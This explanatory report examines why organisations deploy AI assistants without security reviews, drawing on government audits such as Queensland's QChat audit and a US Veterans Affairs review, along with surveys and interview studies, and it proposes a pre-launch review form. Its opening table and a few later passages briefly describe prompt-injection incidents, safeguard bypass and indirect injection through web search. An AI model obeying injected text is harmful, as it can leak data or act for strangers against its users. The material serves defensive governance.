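| Lenovo, 2025 | Prompt injection, and a browser that ran code from replies | Put harmless code into a reply and see whether it runs | The tester might have checked only the customer's window |
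| Eurostar, 2025 | Unchecked conversation history and message IDs | Send the server an altered conversation; test the address for security reports | With no private data at stake, staff might have given the repair a low priority |

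## What government auditors found when they asked for the records

News of an incident rarely reveals whether the deployer had assessed the risks beforehand or looked at its logs. Government auditors can find out, because they can read internal documents that outside researchers never see. They also show their findings to the audited body and publish its reply, so readers can see which findings it disputes.

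### QChat in Queensland

QChat is an assistant that state employees in Queensland, Australia, use to summarise documents, draft text and analyse policy. The Department of Customer Services, Open Data and Small and Family Business, which sets the state's technology policy, built it on OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. Other agencies can subscribe to it. Between 23 February 2024 and 30 June 2025, 18,950 people had 383,000 conversations with QChat. The Department of Transport and Main Roads had 3,020 of these users, who held 72,000 of the conversations.

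The Queensland Audit Office examined how the state's transport department managed the AI assistant QChat and published the results in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). The auditors interviewed staff, read documents and analysed usage data. In the report, "ethical risks" includes privacy, security, reliability, fairness and accountability. The auditors didn't attack QChat, so their findings don't show how well it resists prompt injection.

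In August 2024 the transport department carried out a security assessment of QChat, which recommended measures including an AI policy and strategy, staff training, and procedures for handling privacy and security breaches. A year later the department had not acted on all the recommendations. It still had no department-wide AI policy, and few employees had taken its training course. It also had no full ethical risk assessment, which state policy had required since September 2024.

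The department kept no inventory of its AI systems, so it did not know everywhere it was using AI. It had a dashboard that showed user activity and summarised the types of conversation, but it did not use this to monitor QChat. Reading one in a hundred of its employees' conversations would have been manageable, at about ten a week.

The Queensland Audit Office reported no leak or other harm from QChat, though a department that doesn't monitor an assistant might not notice one. QChat can also do less than the fictional shop's assistant. According to Queensland Government guidance, it can't open files on agencies' shared or private drives. The main dangers are therefore that employees type in protected information or rely on a wrong answer, and training and monitoring are the controls for both.

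The department much more closely supervised another AI system, the roadside cameras that use image recognition to find drivers who are holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. An oversight board met regularly, the department checked the AI's accuracy every week, and people reviewed each suspected offence before the state issued a fine. This system also lacked a full ethical risk assessment, but the department clearly knew how to monitor AI. One possible reason for the difference is that drivers can contest a wrong fine in court, while a poor answer from QChat may go unnoticed.

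### Responsibility split between supplier and user

The department that built QChat and the one that used it each had part of the job.

| Task | Supplier (the department that built QChat) | User (the transport department) |
|---|---|---|
| Block harmful content | Added safety instructions to Microsoft's built-in filters | Relied on these safeguards |
| Keep answers accurate | Let each agency add its own instructions, such as current procedures | Added none |
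| Monitor use | Provided a dashboard, but did not share its data on content safety | Did not use the dashboard for monitoring |
| Check security | Tested the system regularly | Assessed it in August 2024, but did not act on all the recommendations |
| Assess the risks of its use | Wrote a template for assessments | Had not completed a full assessment |

Agencies had a harder time detecting misuse without the content safety data. The supplier logged and monitored this data, but it would have had trouble judging whether a conversation was appropriate for a particular transport official's job. The transport department, which knew what the job involved, couldn't see the data.

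QChat had safeguards from its supplier, but the auditors considered them insufficient on their own, partly because experts had shown that carefully worded prompts can bypass them. The headline of Everingham's press report, *QChat AI tool deployed without proper safeguards*, is somewhat too strong if it suggests that QChat had no safeguards.

A company that buys a chatbot is in a similar position to the transport department. A written agreement can help, as it did with the traffic cameras, which an outside company runs under a contract with performance targets. The department reviews those targets with the company every quarter. A reviewer can test such an arrangement by asking the supplier and the user separately who would notice if an employee pasted in a confidential file, and which record would show it. If each names the other, neither is monitoring for it.

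### Rules that came after the launch

QChat went live about seven months before Queensland introduced its AI governance policy, as Sally Stannard, the head of the transport department, pointed out in her reply to the auditors. The timing explains why the department hadn't followed the policy at first, but not why it still hadn't done so a year later. The Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, made the same point to a parliamentary committee in October 2025, according to the transcript, Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025).

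The instructions were also easy to misread. The policy required agencies to assess AI, but Crown Law, the state's legal service, noted in *Release of Queensland Government Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it did not explicitly address QChat. A Queensland Government page told agencies joining QChat to set up a working group and complete the Foundational AI Risk Assessment (FAIRA), the supplier's template. But the government's FAIRA guideline was advisory, and agencies could use their own method instead.

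None of this guidance covered how often to repeat an assessment or whether to assess systems already in use. An agency could easily conclude that it had no duty to assess an assistant after launch. The auditors recommended that every public body assess the systems it was using as well as those it was developing.

Everingham writes that QChat reportedly moved to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, in April 2025, eight months after the transport department's security assessment. A national framework from June 2024 already recommended reviewing an AI system's risks after major changes, but the state's guidance did not.

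The committee's chair, James Lister, raised the related problem that AI might arrive "by osmosis", as a feature of other software. When a routine update adds a chatbot to an office program, there is no launch date to prompt an assessment. Vagg replied that agencies need to know about AI components in their existing technology as well as about dedicated AI systems.

### Promises and follow-up

Both departments accepted all the recommendations addressed to them. The transport department promised to assess QChat retrospectively and introduce monitoring procedures by 31 December 2025, and to complete a wider training campaign by 30 September 2026.

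The transport department's monitoring plan was meant to repair the split responsibility, but it left some doubt about who would deliver what, and when. The plan depended on content safety data that the supplier promised for "Q2 2026". If that meant a quarter of the Australian financial year, the data was due by the end of December 2025. If it meant a calendar quarter, the data would arrive months after the department had promised to finish its monitoring procedures.

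In August 2026 the supplier issued a new version of the policy, the Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence governance policy* (2026). Agencies must now prepare a FAIRA "or an agreed equivalent" when they evaluate AI, and the requirement applies throughout the system's life. The new version is clearer but still doesn't mention systems already in use. It refers agencies to a separate guideline for when to prepare an assessment.

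Some agencies had complained that the FAIRA was too complex for simple systems. The state responded with a shorter form for low-risk uses such as trials, described in Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment-LITE* (2026). The first part helps the agency decide whether the short form is suitable, so a lot depends on the agency answering it honestly.

None of these documents shows whether the transport department finished its QChat assessment on time. The committee's page, Queensland Parliament's *Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2*, lists the briefing but no committee report. The auditors regularly publish a follow-up, but it relies on agencies' own accounts of their progress. The latest edition, Queensland Audit Office's *2025 status of Auditor-General's recommendations*, covers audits only up to 2023–24. The first official account of progress on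 the QChat promises will therefore probably come from the departments themselves.

### The Dutch survey and the incentive to choose a low rating

A year before the QChat audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed AI across the Dutch central government. In October 2024 it reported that 70 organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems. The organisations said they had not weighed opportunities against risks for more than half of the systems. They didn't know whether 35% of the systems in use were meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals in advance. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

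These figures are a useful baseline, but they cover every kind of AI, including speech-to-text tools and tools that remove names from documents, and 167 of the systems were still experiments. They therefore don't show that half of all Dutch government chatbots lacked a risk assessment. The organisations answered for themselves and had little reason to report an assessment as missing when they had one, so the true share without one may be higher. They may also have left out systems that the people answering didn't know about.

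The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. High-risk systems will have to meet additional conditions under the EU AI Act, so a low rating saves work. The organisations rated most of their systems as "minimal risk". Many of those ratings may be right, since about two-thirds of the systems mainly supported internal processes and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. But an internal tool can leak private data, and the ratings don't show which organisations had considered that risk.

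### Chatbots that write clinical notes

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, gave different ratings to two similar uses of AI. The VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined them in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets staff enter patient information into two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Federal policy requires agencies to identify "high-impact" AI and apply safeguards such as testing before launch and human oversight. The VA labeled Ambient AI Scribe, a tool for drafting clinical notes, as high-impact, but not the chatbots. Its leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed individual users' responsibility.

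The inspectors compared that description with what employees were doing. They found 135 prompts that staff had shared in an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting clinical notes, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026). The prompts show that some employees were using the chatbots for much the same work as the high-impact tool. They can't show how common this use was, because employees chose which prompts to share.

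The department couldn't measure how widely clinicians used the chatbots. Some news outlets reported more than 15,000 users, but Bureaucracy Times suggests that the outlets had added together the active users of two online discussion sites about AI, 10,997 on one and 4,835 on the other. Some people may have used both sites, and being active on either doesn't mean that someone had used a chatbot with a patient's data.

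The department also could not tell afterwards which clinical notes a chatbot had written, and its system for reporting medical errors had no category for AI. Bureaucracy Times reports that the inspectors searched this system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The records don't show whether the chatbots caused no errors or staff reported errors without recording that a chatbot was involved.

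Split responsibility delayed the fix here too. The department shares its error-reporting system with the Defense Health Agency. In 2025 the department's patient safety centre asked that agency to add AI to the list of causes, but no formal decision followed. The department took the matter up again only after the VA Office of Inspector General warned in January 2026 that there was no formal process for reporting and tracking safety problems with generative AI.

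Copilot Chat had no access to web search when the inspectors examined it, but the department has since reported that web search is on. This is a major change for a security reviewer because it opens a route for indirect prompt injection that an assessment of the tool without web search would not cover.

The leaders had some reason to prefer quick access. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of uses, so nobody can test them all before launch, and a 2025 White House memo had told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. But the same memo requires safeguards for high-impact uses, and the department had already judged drafting clinical notes to be high-impact in another tool. The department could have tested the chatbots for that use or told staff not to use them for it.

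The department accepted all three recommendations, one only in principle, and set a target date of April 2027 for all of them. It will write guidance on clinical use, evaluate whether the chatbots need the high-impact safeguards, and include AI in its patient safety monitoring. Bureaucracy Times reported that the official who signed this response resigned in July 2026. The department's chief technology and AI officer had announced his departure in March. Making a named official responsible for a commitment is of little use unless someone else takes it over when that official leaves.

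### Incomplete lists of AI systems

In March 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), like Queensland's transport department, lacked a complete inventory of its AI uses. The IRS's list had 126 active uses in June 2025, but it omitted others and didn't always identify the expected benefits. The agency had also lost skilled staff through job cuts. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a later report that found hundreds of uses, some without a risk assessment. Both reports cover AI in general, so they don't show how many of the unassessed systems were assistants.

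Asking employees can reveal tools missing from the official list. In March 2025, an Australian federal parliamentary committee recommended adding detailed questions about AI to the annual survey of public servants, according to Medianet (2025). A company could do the same, provided that employees don't expect to be punished for answering honestly.

### How far the findings apply to companies

The audits can't provide a failure rate for companies, or even for governments. Darren Brown, Queensland's Assistant Auditor-General, told the committee that there was no complete register of AI in the state's public sector. His office therefore looked for agencies where it could see AI in use, and chose the transport department partly because it had been using QChat for some time. An agency that hid its assistants, or didn't know it had any, was less likely to be reviewed.

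Auditors also measure public bodies against rules that many companies don't have. The transport department failed to complete an assessment that state policy required. A small shop with no AI policy could also fail to complete one without breaking any rule. An audit of this kind might therefore record fewer failures at an organisation with weaker controls.

Companies may do better in one respect, because a shop that pays out false refunds loses its own money and has a direct reason to look for the fault. But most companies don't face an auditor who publishes the results, so they can leave a recommendation unfinished for years without anyone outside knowing.

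The causes are more likely than the percentages to apply to companies. A company that rents a model also shares responsibility with a supplier, may launch its assistant before it has a policy, and uses software that will change after the first assessment. People have an incentive to choose a low rating wherever a higher one would mean more work for them.

A company's internal auditors can usually demand the same documents as government auditors. The QChat case suggests first asking when each recommendation from the last security assessment was completed, with evidence. At the transport department, that request would have revealed the unfinished work without any need to test the assistant.

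## Why reviews are skipped: surveys and interviews

Audits such as Queensland's show in detail how one department left a review unfinished, but not how common this is. Surveys cover far more organisations, though they depend on people admitting their own employer's failings. Three large surveys now include questions about AI: the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), IBM's Cost of a Data Breach report (2026), and the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

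### How many organisations assess AI tools before using them

| | World Economic Forum | IBM | UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 804 people in 92 countries, including 316 heads of information security and 105 chief executives | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | A random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities |
| Period | August to October 2025 | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | August to December 2025 |
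| Who is behind it | The World Economic Forum | The Ponemon Institute did the research; IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed it | The research company Ipsos, for DSIT and the Home Office |
| What the question covered | A process to assess the security of AI tools before deployment | A strict approval process for AI deployments | Practices or processes to manage the cyber security risks of AI |
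| Share that had it | 64% | 38% | 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI |
| Previous edition | 37% | 45% | Not asked |

None of these questions singles out assistants, so the answers also cover coding tools, AI features in office software and much else.

The 64% is probably too high for ordinary deployers. About two-thirds of the World Economic Forum's sample were senior executives, and the largest group among them run information security. The question was whether the organisation has "a process in place". A company can truthfully say yes if the process covers software that the IT department buys, even if the marketing team added a chatbot to the website without telling anyone. The rise from 37% is large enough that something has probably changed, but a different mix of respondents could explain some of it.

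For a business like the fictional shop, the UK survey is the better guide because Ipsos drew a random sample and weighted it to match all UK businesses. Its 24% figure understates how common these processes are among businesses that have adopted AI, because the percentage is of a group that includes businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to assess yet. That group, which was using, adopting or considering AI, made up 31% of all businesses, so the 24% with a process were about 7% of all businesses. By comparison, 21% of all businesses had already adopted some AI tools. Even if every business with a process was among those adopters, only about 35% of adopters would have one. Of the businesses using, adopting or considering AI, another 38% planned to introduce such processes within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

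Much of this neglect comes from businesses not reviewing their security in general. A small business that has never assessed its website is unlikely to assess its chatbot. Only 30% of UK businesses had carried out any risk assessment covering cyber security in the previous year, compared with 72% of large businesses, and 13% of all businesses had commissioned or run a penetration test.

IBM's figures seem to show reviews becoming rarer, which contradicts the World Economic Forum. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares the last two editions of IBM's report. Approval processes fell from 45% to 38%, staff training on AI risks from 36% to 30%, and regular audits for unapproved AI from 34% to 29%, but adversarial testing rose from 22% to 25%.

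I would not read much into these declines -- 

the two editions may not have the same base. IBM (2025) described that year's 34% as a share of the organisations that already had an AI policy, which were only 37% of the sample. If the 29% is a share of all breached organisations, the matching figure for 2025 is about 13%, and audits became more common. The samples also differ from year to year, and the Ponemon Institute didn't choose them at random.

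The figures for written policies are mixed too. The share of breached organisations without a finished AI policy rose from 63% to 68%. The increase came from organisations still drafting a policy, whose share rose from 22% to 33%, while the share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%.

### Access limits and checks after launch

In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), only 40% of the breached organisations used access controls on their AI models and data, and 46% said they secured the logins that machines and agents use. Among the organisations studied, 21% reported a security incident involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls. If "access controls" means the same thing in both figures, about 4% of organisations with controls had an AI security incident, compared with about 32% of those without.

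This comparison is weak, although individual incident reports can't provide one at all. A manager whose AI has just been attacked will naturally conclude that the controls weren't proper. Organisations with good access controls also tend to do other things well, and every organisation in the sample had suffered some kind of breach.

There is less data on checks after launch. In the World Economic Forum's survey, 40% of organisations reviewed their AI tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once. None of these figures shows how many deployers read their assistants' conversation logs, or could find a particular conversation if they had to.

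### Pressure to launch

The research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 service and support leaders in October 2025, and 91% reported pressure from their executives to implement AI. An earlier Gartner report put the figure at 77% (Roche, 2025, *77% of Customer Support Leaders Feel Pressure from Execs to Deploy AI*). The two reports had different subjects, so the difference isn't reliable evidence of a trend.

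Budgets add to the pressure to launch. Gartner (2026) found that service leaders' spending on AI had risen by 38% while their overall budgets had risen by 2%. If AI initially took up a tenth of the budget, spending on everything else fell by about 2%. A manager who has cut other spending to pay for an assistant needs it to go live. Gartner (2026) also found that 80% of service leaders reported pressure to make workforce changes.

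These results concern pressure to launch, not pressure to skip a review, and they don't show how many managers skipped one. Interviews give more direct evidence about that decision. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product management roles in several countries. Nearly a quarter of the survey respondents worked in product marketing. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", and that people who stop a launch without offering a way forward cause a disaster for the company.

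In the survey, 14% of respondents had done adversarial testing of generative AI and 25% had audited it, while 47% had taken steps to protect private data. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to the resources each task needs. A product manager can keep customer records out of a prompt without asking anyone, but testing takes other people's time and can delay the launch.

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. Eleven said testing began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. At that point, a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders win. Another team showed that it could interrupt the sensors behind an AI weather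 forecast. Managers ordered the team to stop, and the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

These testers mostly worked for developers or studied AI at universities, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Their accounts show that an organisation can pay for adversarial testing and still discourage the testers from finding anything, but they don't show how often a shop's manager interferes with a test.

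The conflict predates today's assistants. Ren and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ali and others of people responsible for AI ethics inside companies. These workers struggled to get attention before product launches, had to justify their work to managers who wanted numbers, and lost allies whenever the company reorganised. Smith and colleagues cite other 2023 research in which software engineers saw product managers as the people they had to convince. But the product managers that Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as carrying out standards set by senior leaders. Engineers with concerns may therefore wait for product managers to act, while the product managers wait for senior leaders.

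### Which explanations have evidence behind them

| Proposed cause | Support | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant arrives as a website feature and passes no security check | Partly measured, for software in general | A count of assistants that went live without a check |
| Everyone assumes that another team has done the review | Reported by practitioners and documented by auditors | Asking each team separately who approved the same assistant |
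| The launching team gains and others bear the loss | The gain is reported by practitioners; the loss is conjecture | Records of whose budget paid for incidents |
| Reviewers lack the skill | Measured as people's own opinion | A comparison of what trained and untrained reviewers find |
| The vendor's certificate replaces the deployer's review | Conjecture; reliance on the vendor's reputation is measured | Purchase files that show what the buyer accepted as proof |
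| A trial becomes the product | Conjecture, with a few cases that fit | The dates of trials, launches and reviews |
| A written risk creates legal exposure | Conjecture | Interviews with managers and lawyers who chose not to write one |

The best evidence about website features comes from how businesses buy software. In the UK survey, 22% considered cyber security to a large extent when they bought new software, while 70% said it wasn't a major concern or that they didn't consider it at all. A medium-sized retailer or wholesaler told DSIT's interviewers that it had adopted a customer database without multi-factor authentication, even though an employee had pointed this out beforehand.

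Another business in those interviews was wary of AI and ran only a restricted website chatbot, which it compared to "talking to our website". It may be right about its own chatbot, but website chatbots can also relay text that other people wrote on the site. Kaya and colleagues found shop chatbots that repeated customer reviews.

Large businesses are more careful buyers, and 69% of them weigh security heavily. Their problem is more often that several teams could do the review, so each can assume another has done it. One product manager in Smith and colleagues' study said they trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool, because so much bureaucracy comes before a launch. In IBM's study, only 19% of organisations reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI. Respondents could tick several answers, so the other 81% didn't necessarily keep the teams apart.

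The smallest businesses have no other team to handle reviews. DSIT's survey asked for the person most responsible for cyber security, and in businesses with fewer than ten employees, only 3% of those people had a specific IT role. Most were owners, chief executives or other managers. In these businesses, lack of skill is a more plausible reason for skipping reviews than confusion about who is responsible.

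Lack of skill is also a problem in product teams. Of Smith and colleagues' respondents, 77% said it was unclear what responsible use of AI looks like, 46% lacked resources or tools, and 39% lacked training. These questions covered fairness and transparency as well as security, so they don't measure how many people could test for prompt injection. Ren and colleagues found that organisations often gave the work to junior people. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and another test team consisted of four part-time interns.

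Only 11% of businesses in the UK data required any certificate from their suppliers, which is weak support for the idea that buyers accept a vendor's certificate in place of their own review. More businesses, 38%, said security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. These buyers treated the vendor's reputation as the assurance a certificate is supposed to give. IBM found similar rates of security incidents with AI from outside vendors and with open-source AI, which suggests that buyers still need to check how a vendor's product is set up.

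The share of large businesses that required a certificate from suppliers rose from 21% to 41% in a year. This is progress if buyers also review their own configuration, but it could lead to more skipped reviews if they accept the certificate instead.

There is less evidence that trials turn into products without a review. New York described its MyCity chatbot as being in testing while the public was already using it, and Microsoft has described how an agent's permissions grow after launch. These cases show that it can happen, but not what share of missing reviews it explains.

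The legal explanation has some basis, since Snap's own "high" rating counted against it in the regulator's provisional findings. A cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer to write less. But the law required Snap to have an assessment, and a better one ended the case. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research on companies' reluctance to publish test results for fear of damaging their reputation, but a company can keep an internal record without publishing it.

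Some organisations may also choose to do little. An engineer at an online retailer told Ren and colleagues that the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry. The company reasoned that regulators would go after the worst offender and that stricter safety measures would make the product less pleasant to use. One engineer's account can't show how common this is, but more training wouldn't change this company's behaviour, because it understood the choice it was making.

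### The case for launching quickly

Reviews delay the help that assistants give some customers. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026, and 50% said their interactions were easier when companies used generative AI. But 87% said it was essential to be able to reach a human, which is a reason for caution.

Slow reviews may also push people towards unapproved tools. If an employer takes six months to approve an assistant, its staff can meanwhile paste customer records into a public chatbot, and the employer will have no log. In IBM's study, the share of organisations with a security incident involving unapproved AI rose from 20% to 43%. Breaches of this kind cost 5.39 million dollars on average, compared with 4.99 million for all breaches. The World Economic Forum also warns that too many controls create friction.

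This evidence shows that unapproved AI is a serious problem, but not that slow reviews cause it. According to IBM's figures, strict approval became less common over the same period. If it were the main reason people used unapproved AI, we would expect it to have become more common. The likelier explanation is that AI tools became more useful and easier to get. Still, a review that takes months gives people a reason to avoid it.

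How long a review is worth waiting for depends on what the assistant can do. Suppose the fictional shop expects its assistant to save 50 euros a day in staff time. Waiting three days for a review would cost the shop 150 euros, far less than the 1,400 euros it could lose if a stranger diverted 20 parcels. Waiting six weeks would cost 2,100 euros, more than that loss. The shop could also launch the assistant with only its help pages while somebody reviews the order tools. It would get part of the benefit during the review, and a stranger couldn't use the assistant to divert parcels.

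### Changes to the process

The strongest statistical evidence for a remedy concerns written policy. In Smith and colleagues' survey, the odds that respondents had carried out adversarial testing were 14 times as high when their employer had a policy on generative AI. Leadership commitment had a weaker association, with odds 1.9 to 4.4 times as high for each practice. Smith and colleagues describe the practices as that many times more likely, which overstates the results. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of people without a policy had done adversarial testing, odds 14 times as high would mean that just over 40% of people with a policy had done it, which is more than eight times the share.

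Even the corrected figure doesn't prove that writing a policy leads to testing. The same people reported both at one point in time, and a company that takes security seriously is likely to have both a policy and a test budget. The policy may also require testing. The survey measured what people said they did, so it can't show whether their products became safer.

Based on the interviews, it may help to attach the review to a step that the launching team can't avoid. One product manager described a company tool that assigns a number to each data request once somebody approves it. The number goes into the product's record, where security, compliance or accounting staff can look it up later. Ren and colleagues cite research that found teams could add fairness checks to privacy assessments they already had to do. In both cases, people don't have to remember a separate procedure.

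For the shop, the unavoidable step is the login to the order system. A marketing manager can add a chat window to the website alone, but the assistant can't change an address until somebody issues it a key. The person who issues keys could ask for a short form first:

> 1. Who can talk to the assistant, and do they have to log in?
> 2. Which of its sources can an outsider edit?
> 3. Which systems can it read or change, and with which login?
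> 4. Who will switch it off if something goes wrong, and who does it when that person is away?
> 5. Attach the log of a test conversation from today, including any tool calls.

A help-page bot with no tools and no outside text could go live the same day. It needs no key, so whoever controls the website's code would have to ask for its form. For anything else, the reviewers would have ten working days. If they missed the deadline, the assistant could launch with its tools off, so a slow review would delay only the dangerous part.

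No trial has tested this form, and its questions are based on the failures described earlier. The fourth question requires a deputy because the US Department of Veterans Affairs lost the official who had signed its promises. The fifth makes working logs a condition of launch because some platforms have them off by default. The manager must attach a record from the logs, since a box saying that logging is on could be ticked without checking.

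The form won't help if the people who test the assistant depend on the manager who wants to launch it. The testers should report to someone who gains nothing from an early launch. In a small company, that may have to be the managing director. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, when changes are still easy to make. The shop could start by testing the vendor's demonstration version before it signs the contract.

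Customers can put similar pressure on vendors. A small technology business told DSIT's interviewers that it was looking into Cyber Essentials, a UK certificate for basic security controls, only because clients kept asking for it. The certificate covers things like firewalls and software updates, so buyers learn little from it about an assistant's tools. But they can also ask for a sample log or recent test results, and if enough customers ask, the vendor has a commercial reason to prepare them.
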